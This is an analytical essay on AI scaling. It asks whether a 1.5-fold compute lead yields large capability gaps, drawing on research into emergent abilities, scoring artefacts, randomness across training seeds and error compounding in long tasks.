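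Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on newly discovered physics, an enormous investment and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, depended on a less obvious threshold, the aircraft's range. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't matter for an Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The aircraft that made the flight crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. One with two thirds of the range would have failed to cross, so in this case a 1.5-fold difference did separate success from failure.

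But a jump in a trend does not always give anyone a long lead. Several teams were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919, so the winners were unlikely to be alone for long. The United States, by contrast, had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one. A jump is not always useful either. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years.

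### Access for many, new abilities for a few

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) take an intermediate view in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argue that falling costs have two effects at once. Through the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Through the performance effect, any given budget buys better performance, so the largest investors can reach new capabilities.

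Image recognition illustrates the access effect. Training a system to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with two thirds of the leader's budget would match the leader's result a little under four months later, and one with a hundredth of the budget would match it about three and a half years later.

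To show the two effects together, Pilz and colleagues imagine an ability, X, that appears above a certain level of performance. The largest investors reach it first, then smaller companies, and finally academics and individuals. By then the largest investors may have a newer ability, Y. Pilz and colleagues accept that small increases in compute sometimes bring large improvements, citing three-digit addition, though Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have argued that many such jumps result from how performance is scored. Where a real threshold exists, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to face less competition, or none, until costs fall far enough for others to cross it.

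The leader's gain during that window depends on how the model is used. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on a standard test of handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and after that a better model had little practical value. In algorithmic trading, a marginal speed advantage can be worth a lot for as long as it lasts. A leader may also keep customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its model into products that are hard to leave. Fogelson and colleagues add contests in which only rank matters, such as a government contract that goes to the best-performing model. A small increase in compute can decide such a contest even when the two models are almost equally good.

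For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's budget stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency improvements, and that each uses only the models it trains itself. The window would last longer if the leader had secret algorithms, and would end immediately if it published its model's parameters. Actual lags can be longer than a 1.5-fold compute advantage alone would suggest. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Differences in algorithms may explain part of that lag, and the compute advantage was probably larger than 1.5-fold.

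The window can also help people other than the leader. Pilz and colleagues want developers who discover a dangerous ability to tell governments, so that governments can prepare defences before others acquire it. At the ImageNet rate, governments would have years before small developers acquired the ability, but only months before a developer with nearly as much compute as the leader did.

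## Are sudden jumps in test scores real or produced by the scoring?

A 1.5-fold compute advantage opens a wide gap only where the transition width, W, is small. The best-known evidence for narrow transitions comes from test scores published between 2020 and 2022. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind many of those scores, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and recent frontier models have taken at least hundreds of times as much. Although the scores are dated, the dispute over them still matters because people still infer thresholds from similar charts.

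### Abilities that smaller models lacked

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that developers can predict a model's overall loss but not its specific abilities. One of their examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in eight sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version was right 80% of the time.

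*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) supplied the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In practice, the researchers looked for scores that stay near random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. GPT-3 rose above chance on three-digit addition and subtraction at 2.3 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it did no better than guessing until 3.1 × 10^23. Two of the researchers also reviewed the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many people, and labelled 67 emergent and 58 smoothly improving. On most of the rest, either no model beat chance or the scores were too erratic to classify.

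Their best illustration of unpredictability is the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and proposed training one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, but it beat chance once Google scaled its training up to 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

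The label "emergent" only requires a score clearly above chance, which may still be far from reliable. DeepMind's Gopher counts as having an emergent ability on a test of truthful answers because its largest version scored a little over 20 points above random. Emergence therefore marks the bottom of the S-curve, while W measures the climb from 10% to 90%. An ability could rise above chance abruptly and then need a thousand times more compute to become reliable.

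Wei and colleagues also found that the model with more compute did not always have the ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while the largest GPT-3 and the largest version of LaMDA, another Google model, did not. LaMDA failed even though it had used 1.9 times as much training compute as that PaLM model. The likely reasons include PaLM's better training data, with more code and more languages, and changes to the network's design.

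### How exact-match scoring bends a smooth curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 conference paper, proposed that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right, which happens with probability

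p × p × … × p = p^L.

Take the sum of two four-digit numbers, with a five-digit answer and one token per digit:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-digit accuracy from 50% to 70% adds 14 points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. Each increase reduces the average number of wrong digits by exactly one. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not true of real errors, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves well.

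Small test sets exaggerate the effect. If a model's true success rate is 0.1% and the test has 200 questions, the model has an 82% chance of getting none right and appearing to lack the ability.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-3 two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model answered correctly more often than chance.

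They also examined emergence that other people had reported, and found that at most 5 of 39 scoring methods in BIG-Bench showed any sign of it. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent were scored by exact match or by a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the right option gets the highest probability and nothing otherwise. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two methods. More directly, LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities.

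Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved smoothly with size, but the share of pictures rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters also improved smoothly, but their scores jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a short series right.

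The paper does not deny that models can have emergent abilities. It concludes that some of the reported ones are artefacts of scoring.

### A smooth rise can still be narrow

Whether a rise in scores is sharp, whether anyone could have predicted it and whether it matters to users are separate questions. A smooth curve under edit distance is mostly evidence about whether the rise was predictable. It doesn't show how much compute the rise takes, which determines the gap between two rivals.

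The formula itself can be pushed further on this point. Suppose the loss on each token of the answer falls as compute to the power −a. Since p = exp(−loss), the chance of a fully correct answer is exp(−L × loss). To go from 10% to 90%, L × loss has to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22, whatever the value of L. The transition width is therefore

W = 22^(1/a).

Requiring a longer answer shifts the curve of test scores toward higher compute but doesn't make it any narrower on a logarithmic scale. Scores on short answers appear to rise more gradually on a chart mainly because the smallest models plotted are already partway up the curve.

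*W* can be narrow only if *a* is large, and for arithmetic *a* seems to have been very large. With the exponent of 0.155 that Gundlach and colleagues used for loss on general text, *W* would be several hundred million. GPT-3's largest version had 13.6 times the compute of the next largest. If the loss on three-digit sums had fallen only at the rate for general text, accuracy would have risen from the smaller model's 8% to about 19%. It rose to 80%, which requires an exponent of about 0.93. Some of this steepness may come from marking only the model's single most likely answer, which turns a small lead in probability into a full mark. But exact-match scoring alone does not turn ordinary progress on text into a jump of that size, so the larger model really was much better at addition.

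Earlier work had found that loss could improve smoothly while models' answers changed qualitatively. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes how GPT-3 models of different sizes answered who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest gave little probability to the correct names. Larger ones answered with a president but favoured George Washington both times. Only even larger models got both right, and the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly across all sizes.

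Wei and colleagues found something similar on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers fell steadily as models grew, even among those whose scores stayed at chance, so the small models were improving before their scores showed it. On three of the tasks, which asked for written answers, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where scores rose sharply.

### Thresholds under gentler scoring

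If scoring alone caused the jumps, giving partial credit should remove them. Wei and colleagues tried several measures that give partial credit for text resembling the right answer, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained on all three tasks they checked. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these measures are also abrupt. For example, BLEU in its usual form gives zero to a correct three-word answer because the answer contains no run of four matching words.

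In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted the models' scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size.

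For the two sets of exam questions, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold appeared with both. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but this was misleading. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that is certain of a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve a great deal by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. The curves fell to 0.75 and went lower only once the loss passed the threshold. This weakens the 2023 LaMDA result, since the Brier score can improve smoothly even if knowledge doesn't.

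This is still only weak evidence for a narrow transition, because the scores of Du and colleagues' models climbed gradually after the threshold. The threshold loss of 2.2 also depends on the text and tokens they used, so it can't be compared with the losses OpenAI has published. They caution that larger models may have no further thresholds of this kind.

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right measure. An invoice total with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one misplaced symbol may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about practical and policy uses generally in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. A developer whose model gets 90% of digits right can sell a rough calculator, while a rival at 70% can't, even if accuracy rises smoothly between those two levels.

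The gap between the two models shrinks if the user can recognise a correct answer and let each model retry. In the five-digit example, the models get 59% and 17% of whole answers right on a single attempt, a gap of 42 points. With ten attempts each, the better model succeeds almost always and the worse one 84% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

### How far ahead anyone can predict a threshold

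If rivals and governments can predict a jump, they have time to prepare, even if it is just as sharp. Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning by finetuning models, which means giving them a short extra round of training on examples of one task. Finetuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be.

They modelled the score as flat until pretraining loss fell to a certain level, the point of emergence, and as rising linearly as loss fell further. They then measured how this point moved with the number of finetuning examples and extrapolated to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss at emergence was within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. In some cases, the prediction required only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared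 without finetuning.

At 24-fold annual growth in effective compute, a factor of four gives about five months' warning, more than three times the six-week window that a 1.5-fold margin creates. But an error of 0.1 is too large to predict which of two close rivals will cross the threshold first, because under the loss law that Gundlach and colleagues used, a 1.5-fold margin changes the loss of models of that size by only about 0.02.

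The method also suggests a way for a follower to catch up. It works because finetuned models show an ability with less compute, so where it predicted an ability from models with a quarter of the compute otherwise needed, finetuning had offset roughly a fourfold shortage. A follower with two thirds of the leader's compute could do the same if it knew which ability it wanted and had examples. But the finetuned models often scored only slightly above chance, so finetuning might make an ability detectable without making it reliable.

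Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracked individual questions from 12 benchmarks across five families of models. On one science test, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

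Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and its closest competitor 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong despite giving the right option twice the probability. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, so the remedy from 2023 does not work for everything.

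*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) cites research in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. Its own experiments, on models with 4 to 268 million parameters, suggest another source of false irregularity, which is that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not reliably find even the ordinary scaling law for loss. With 256 combinations, the law was clear and accurate. Some abilities may therefore seem to arrive late only because the small models were badly tuned.

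They also rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss. Rivals seldom share training data, and reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and ability, as seen with GPT-4o and o3. Most experiments in this debate used models trained without reinforcement learning, so their thresholds may not apply to current reasoning models.

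### Transition widths from published scores

We can roughly estimate W from two scores and the compute behind them if we assume the logistic curve used for the gap formula. In the rows below, the GPT-3 scores for two-digit addition and unscrambling come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. Ganguli and colleagues give the other scores, and Wei and colleagues list the compute for GPT-3. The compute ratio for Google's program-writing models depends on whether the larger one was also trained on more text, so that row gives a range.

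| Task | Scores | Compute ratio | Estimated W | Largest gap at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 12% to 56% | 1.9 | 4 | 33 points |
| Three-digit addition | 8% to 80% | 13.6 | 20 | 15 points |
| Writing short programs | 6% to 13% | 2 to 4 | 40 to 1,500 | 6 to 12 points |
| Unscrambling words such as "volwskagen" | 19% to 40% | 26 | about 1 million | 3 points |

The first row is a rare case in which two published models differ by a small margin and one is far better. It is also the steepest step on its curve, and picking the steepest step each time would make the transition look narrow on every curve. Estimating W instead from the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which scored 9%, to the 13-billion one gives 15 and a largest gap of 16 points.

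The prompt mattered more than the compute. The 13-billion-parameter version solved 15% of two-digit sums with no worked examples in the prompt, 73% with one and 56% with fifty. A follower with a better prompt could easily have beaten a leader with 1.9 times the compute.

Three-digit addition, the classic example of a sudden jump, gives a W of 20, close to the crude estimate of 24 for FrontierMath. At that width, a 1.5-fold margin gives one side only a moderate advantage. But the W of 20 comes from the assumed shape of the curve, because no model was measured between the two that define the jump. The step between those two models is 13.6-fold, equal to more than six successive 1.5-fold steps. Gopher's step on MMLU, from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters, is 43-fold, equal to about nine.

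Such data do fix the average gap between two rivals. If one has 1.5 times the other's compute and both move up through the whole range from 8% to 80%, their scores differ by about 11 points on average, provided that scores never fall as compute rises. If the curve is gradual, the gap stays near 11 points throughout. If the whole rise happens at a single point, the gap is 72 points for about a sixth of the time and zero for the rest. The published scores fit both cases equally well.

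The evidence for smooth improvement has the same limit. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves in 2023 through only four GPT-3 models, and the fourth used 26 times as much compute as the third. The curves can show that the smaller models were improving, but they can't rule out a steep rise between the third and the fourth.

Snapshots from a single training run show how scores change over much smaller steps in compute. Du and colleagues saved each of their three largest models after every 43 billion tokens, so beyond the second snapshot, neighbouring points are less than 1.5-fold apart in compute. At that spacing, the exam and mathematics scores rise gradually once they are above chance. This is the most direct evidence here that a small compute advantage makes a small difference on a broad benchmark. However, a snapshot partway through a run is not fully equivalent to a finished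 model, and nobody repeated the runs to measure how much the threshold varies by chance. Each curve also averages over many questions, so, like the ECI, it can hide sudden changes on individual questions.

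## Why single abilities can appear suddenly inside a network

A network's loss and test scores can change smoothly even when single abilities change abruptly. Research on how networks learn suggests that these abrupt changes happen and that their timing is partly random.

### How sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of this on three assumptions:

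1. A network's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and at any moment the network either has a given skill or lacks it.
2. Networks learn the most often useful skills first, and larger networks get further down the list.
3. The frequencies follow a power law, so a few skills are useful constantly and a great many only rarely.

In the simplest version, predicting each token depends on one skill. The share of tokens that need the k-th skill on the list is

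p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / Z,

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall and Z is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. The loss on a token is b until the network learns the skill, and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills therefore has an average loss of

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) × n^(−α) / (αZ).

The part of the loss above a is a power law in n, even though every skill arrives in a single step.

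For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. Suppose a follower's model has 1,000 skills. A leader with 1.5 times the compute can train a model about 22% larger. The theory assumes that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the leader's model has 1,220 skills. Its loss above the floor is only 1.6% lower, because the 220 extra skills together matter for less than 1% of tokens, and each matters for about one token in 25,000. But the follower has none of those 220 skills. On this theory, even a small compute advantage gives the leader some abilities that the follower lacks. These abilities are rare in the training text, but they may still be important.

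To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles at once. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the overall loss fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) ran a similar test with 64 puzzles and found that the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median puzzle. They also argue that frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which a network learns skills, because some skills make others easier to learn. For example, a network that can already square numbers can compute an eighth power by squaring three times.

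Sudden improvements are less clear-cut in models trained on real language. Across the Pythia models, loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, and only some tokens showed a single sharp drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but they concede that learning may simply be gradual.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, which draws on more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They followed individual tokens and found that the loss on each one typically stayed flat, fell over a short stretch and levelled off. They could reconstruct the shape of the overall loss curve from the times of these drops. However, they fitted a single S-curve to each token, which assumes one main drop.

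Their results also bear on the transition width, W. Drops late in training took about as many steps as early ones. Since more compute had already been used by then, the late drops spanned a smaller factor of compute. If whole tasks behave like tokens, abilities at the frontier may have narrower transitions than easy ones.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change inside language models involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. One kind, the induction head, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Once a model has induction heads, it is much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name comes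 up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the benefit these models got from earlier text (the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th) rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. Disabling the heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of this benefit. For large models, the only evidence is that the two changes happened at the same time.

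For a model of fixed size, going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doubles the compute. If we treat that as W = 2, a 1.5-fold margin could produce a gap of 57 percentage points. But frontier rivals don't differ in this way, because large models go through the change in the first 1–2% of training. An abrupt change during training makes two finished models differ only if one run ends before it happens.

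### Chance in training

Two training runs with the same data, settings and compute can turn out differently because each starts from random parameter values and uses the data in a random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Most charts of ability against scale show one run per model size, so readers can't separate the effect of scale from luck.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. Below a minimum size, no run succeeded. Above it, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that mostly succeeded. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, performance jumped suddenly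 as the models grew with one seed and followed a nearly straight line with another. Making the networks wider lowered the share of successes over part of the range.

The researchers also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions, using 80 seeds:

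- With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't give valid answers.
- With 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while the others reached 25%, the score for guessing, or more.
- With more than 20%, every run scored around the guessing level or better.

A version with three times as many parameters needed only 10% exam questions for every run to reach about that level. These runs differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the right format, which is a modest ability. The split also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, so it was not caused by all-or-nothing scoring. But the training loss varied smoothly across the 80 runs, so a developer comparing only training losses would have had little sign of which kind of run it had.

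Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The four tasks were copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing which of two people's names should come next in a sentence. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy a string, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

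To find the cause, the researchers compared the first saved snapshot of a model that could do a task with the snapshot just before it. When they copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply, and the earlier model could do the task. So the earlier model already had most of what it needed and lacked only the right attention patterns. The snapshots were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the patch brought the ability forward by less than 1% of training.

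Further experiments on artificial tasks suggest why luck matters. Models got stuck for long periods before finding the right attention pattern, and longer inputs made the pattern harder to find. When the researchers nudged attention towards the correct pattern, a model that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000. Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified model grows with the square of the input's length.

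### A small margin buys a better chance

If luck decides whether a run acquires an ability, the S-curve used for the gap formula can describe the share of runs that succeed. Suppose that W is 9, that the follower's run has a 40% chance of acquiring the ability, and that the leader puts all of its 1.5-fold compute into one run. The leader's chance is then 60%. If the two runs are independent, the possible results are:

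- only the leader has the ability: 36%
- only the follower has it: 16%
- both have it: 24%
- neither has it: 24%

The gap averages 20 percentage points over many pairs of runs, which matches the earlier formula for W = 9. In any one pair, though, each side either has the ability or lacks it. When only one side has it, that side is the follower nearly a third of the time.

The leader could instead use its extra compute for a second run. With only 1.5 times the follower's compute, it can't make both runs as large as the follower's, so at least one must be smaller. The table gives the chance that at least one run succeeds, with run sizes in units of the follower's compute.

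| Runs | Chance if W = 9 | Chance if W = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower: one run of 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Leader: one run of 1.5 | 60% | 50% |
| Leader: one run of 1 and one of 0.5 | 49% | 55% |
| Leader: two runs of 0.75 | 47% | 56% |

Two smaller runs are better than one large run only when the chance of success rises slowly with compute. The follower can also split its compute, which at W = 100 raises its chance from 40% to 45%. But neither side can keep splitting indefinitely, since Zhao and colleagues found a minimum size below which every run failed. The smaller models would also be weaker at most other things.

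The six-week window can also last longer by chance, because a follower whose run fails may have to wait for its next one. If the next run comes three months later, with W = 9 and 24-fold annual growth, its chance of success is about 77%. The leader would then have the ability alone for at least three months, with a 23% chance of longer. A follower could shorten the wait by training the same model further or by finding a better method, as the attention experiments suggest.

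### Why luck matters less for broad abilities

The two studies of chance used narrow tasks and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues judged each task mainly by a single prompt, but found that different prompts for the same task began to work at different times. A test with many prompts would therefore show a more gradual improvement.

Models also seem to learn abilities in a fairly regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks at different times but in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order). Wang and colleagues found that individual tokens were learned at similar times in three runs with different seeds. In an arithmetic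 experiment, they also found that changing the mixture of training examples left the overall order largely intact but changed the positions of individual examples, especially those learned late. A follower therefore probably won't acquire an ability far ahead of its general level by luck. But luck could easily determine which rival passes a threshold when both are close to it, as they usually are when r is 1.5.

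Broad scores hide most of this variation. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two runs stood out as abnormal. But models with almost the same score got different questions right. On individual questions from two science tests, agreement between seeds was only about halfway between chance level and perfect agreement.

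The same averaging makes a leader's advantage more reliable on abilities that draw on many skills. Suppose a task's score is the percentage of 100 skills that a model has, and each skill independently has a 60% chance of appearing in the leader's run and a 40% chance in the follower's. The leader will score about 60 and the follower about 40, each give or take 5 points. The follower scores higher well under 1% of the time, compared with 16% when the task depends on a single skill.

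## Do long tasks magnify small gains in reliability?

Small differences in reliability could matter much more in a task where every step has to go right than in a score that averages over many skills. One failure can ruin the whole result of such a task, but it barely changes an average.

### Small gains per step

The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* uses this idea to argue for spending more on AI. It argues that most of the economic value lies in tasks with many steps, where gains in accuracy compound. This is a response to the common objection that, beyond some level, the next point of accuracy on short questions seems too expensive because each one requires multiplying compute and data. For simplicity, the post assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently and that the task succeeds only if every step does.

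A model that gets each step right with probability p then finishes a task of H steps with probability p^H, the same arithmetic as in exact-match scoring. Setting this to 50% gives the length of task that the model finishes half the time:

H₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p).

A model with 98% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 34 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point of accuracy but makes the feasible task ten times as long.

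The post claimed that success on long tasks improves exponentially. A commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that for a task of given length, the chance of success is only a power of p. The length of the longest feasible task does grow quickly, since it is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate.

The argument applies well to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a series of actions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

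### A test of pure execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that almost nothing but reliability could affect the results. They gave each model a dictionary matching five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

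They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that were about as accurate on the first turn, so a one-turn test would have missed the difference.

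A model that stayed at 99% per turn would have lasted 69 turns. These models fell short of that partly because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. When the history had no errors, models of over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

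Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the chain formula holds, GPT-5 made one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,900. The gap between their success rates would be widest on a task of about 4,000 steps, which GPT-5 would finish 66% of the time and Claude 13%. So even with a fivefold difference in error rates, there is no task length at which one model nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails.

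### How fast errors fall with compute

The chain formula links errors to task length. To understand the effect of a compute margin, we also need to know how errors depend on compute. Two plausible answers lead to very different conclusions.

Suppose first that the error rate per step falls as compute to the power −β, much as loss does. A side with r times as much compute as its rival can then complete tasks r^β times as long. With β = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, a side with 1.5 times the compute can complete tasks 13% longer.

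As with exact-match answers, the transition width does not depend on the length of the task. It is W = 21.9^(1/β), or about 29,000 at β = 0.3. The leader's success rate is never more than about 4 percentage points above the follower's. To bring W down to 3, β would have to be about 2.8, so doubling compute would have to cut errors by a factor of seven.

Suppose instead, as in the forum post, that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 percentage points, a 1.5-fold margin adds 0.9 points whatever the follower's accuracy. The table compares the two laws by the number of steps each side can complete with a 50% chance of success.

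| Follower's accuracy per step | Follower's length | Leader's length, power law (β = 0.3) | Leader's length, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 98% | 34 | 39 | 62 |
| 99% | 69 | 78 | 580 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 156 | impossible: accuracy above 100% |

If accuracy follows the straight line, longer tasks do have sharper thresholds. W is 4.2 for a task of 69 steps and 1.16 for one of 693, so a 1.5-fold margin could easily decide who can do the longer one. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the line must bend, and the most dramatic results come from the part of the line just before it stops being accurate.

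Nostalgebraist suggested using the logarithm of the odds of success instead of accuracy. If the log odds rise linearly with log compute, accuracy never passes 100%, and near 100% the error rate falls as a power of compute. The most natural way to fix the straight-line model of accuracy therefore gives the power law again, with its small effect.

### Recovery from mistakes

Both versions assume that one mistake ruins the task. In practice, a programmer who breaks something can usually fix it, and so can an agent that notices the problem.

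A toy model shows how much a long task can magnify a small gain in reliability. In the model, success lies 20 steps ahead of the starting point and failure 20 steps behind it, and each action moves the work one step forward or back. If each action has a 55% chance of moving the work forward, the agent succeeds 98% of the time. At 45%, it succeeds 2% of the time. An agent that needed 20 correct actions in a row would almost always fail at either rate.

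The threshold is sharp because the odds of finishing equal the odds of a single forward step raised to the 20th power. If the single-step odds grow with compute to the power 0.3, the odds of finishing grow with compute to the power 6, and W is only about 2.1. A leader with 1.5 times the follower's compute might then move forward on 51.5% of its steps and the follower on 48.5%, in which case the leader would finish 77% of the time and the follower 23%.

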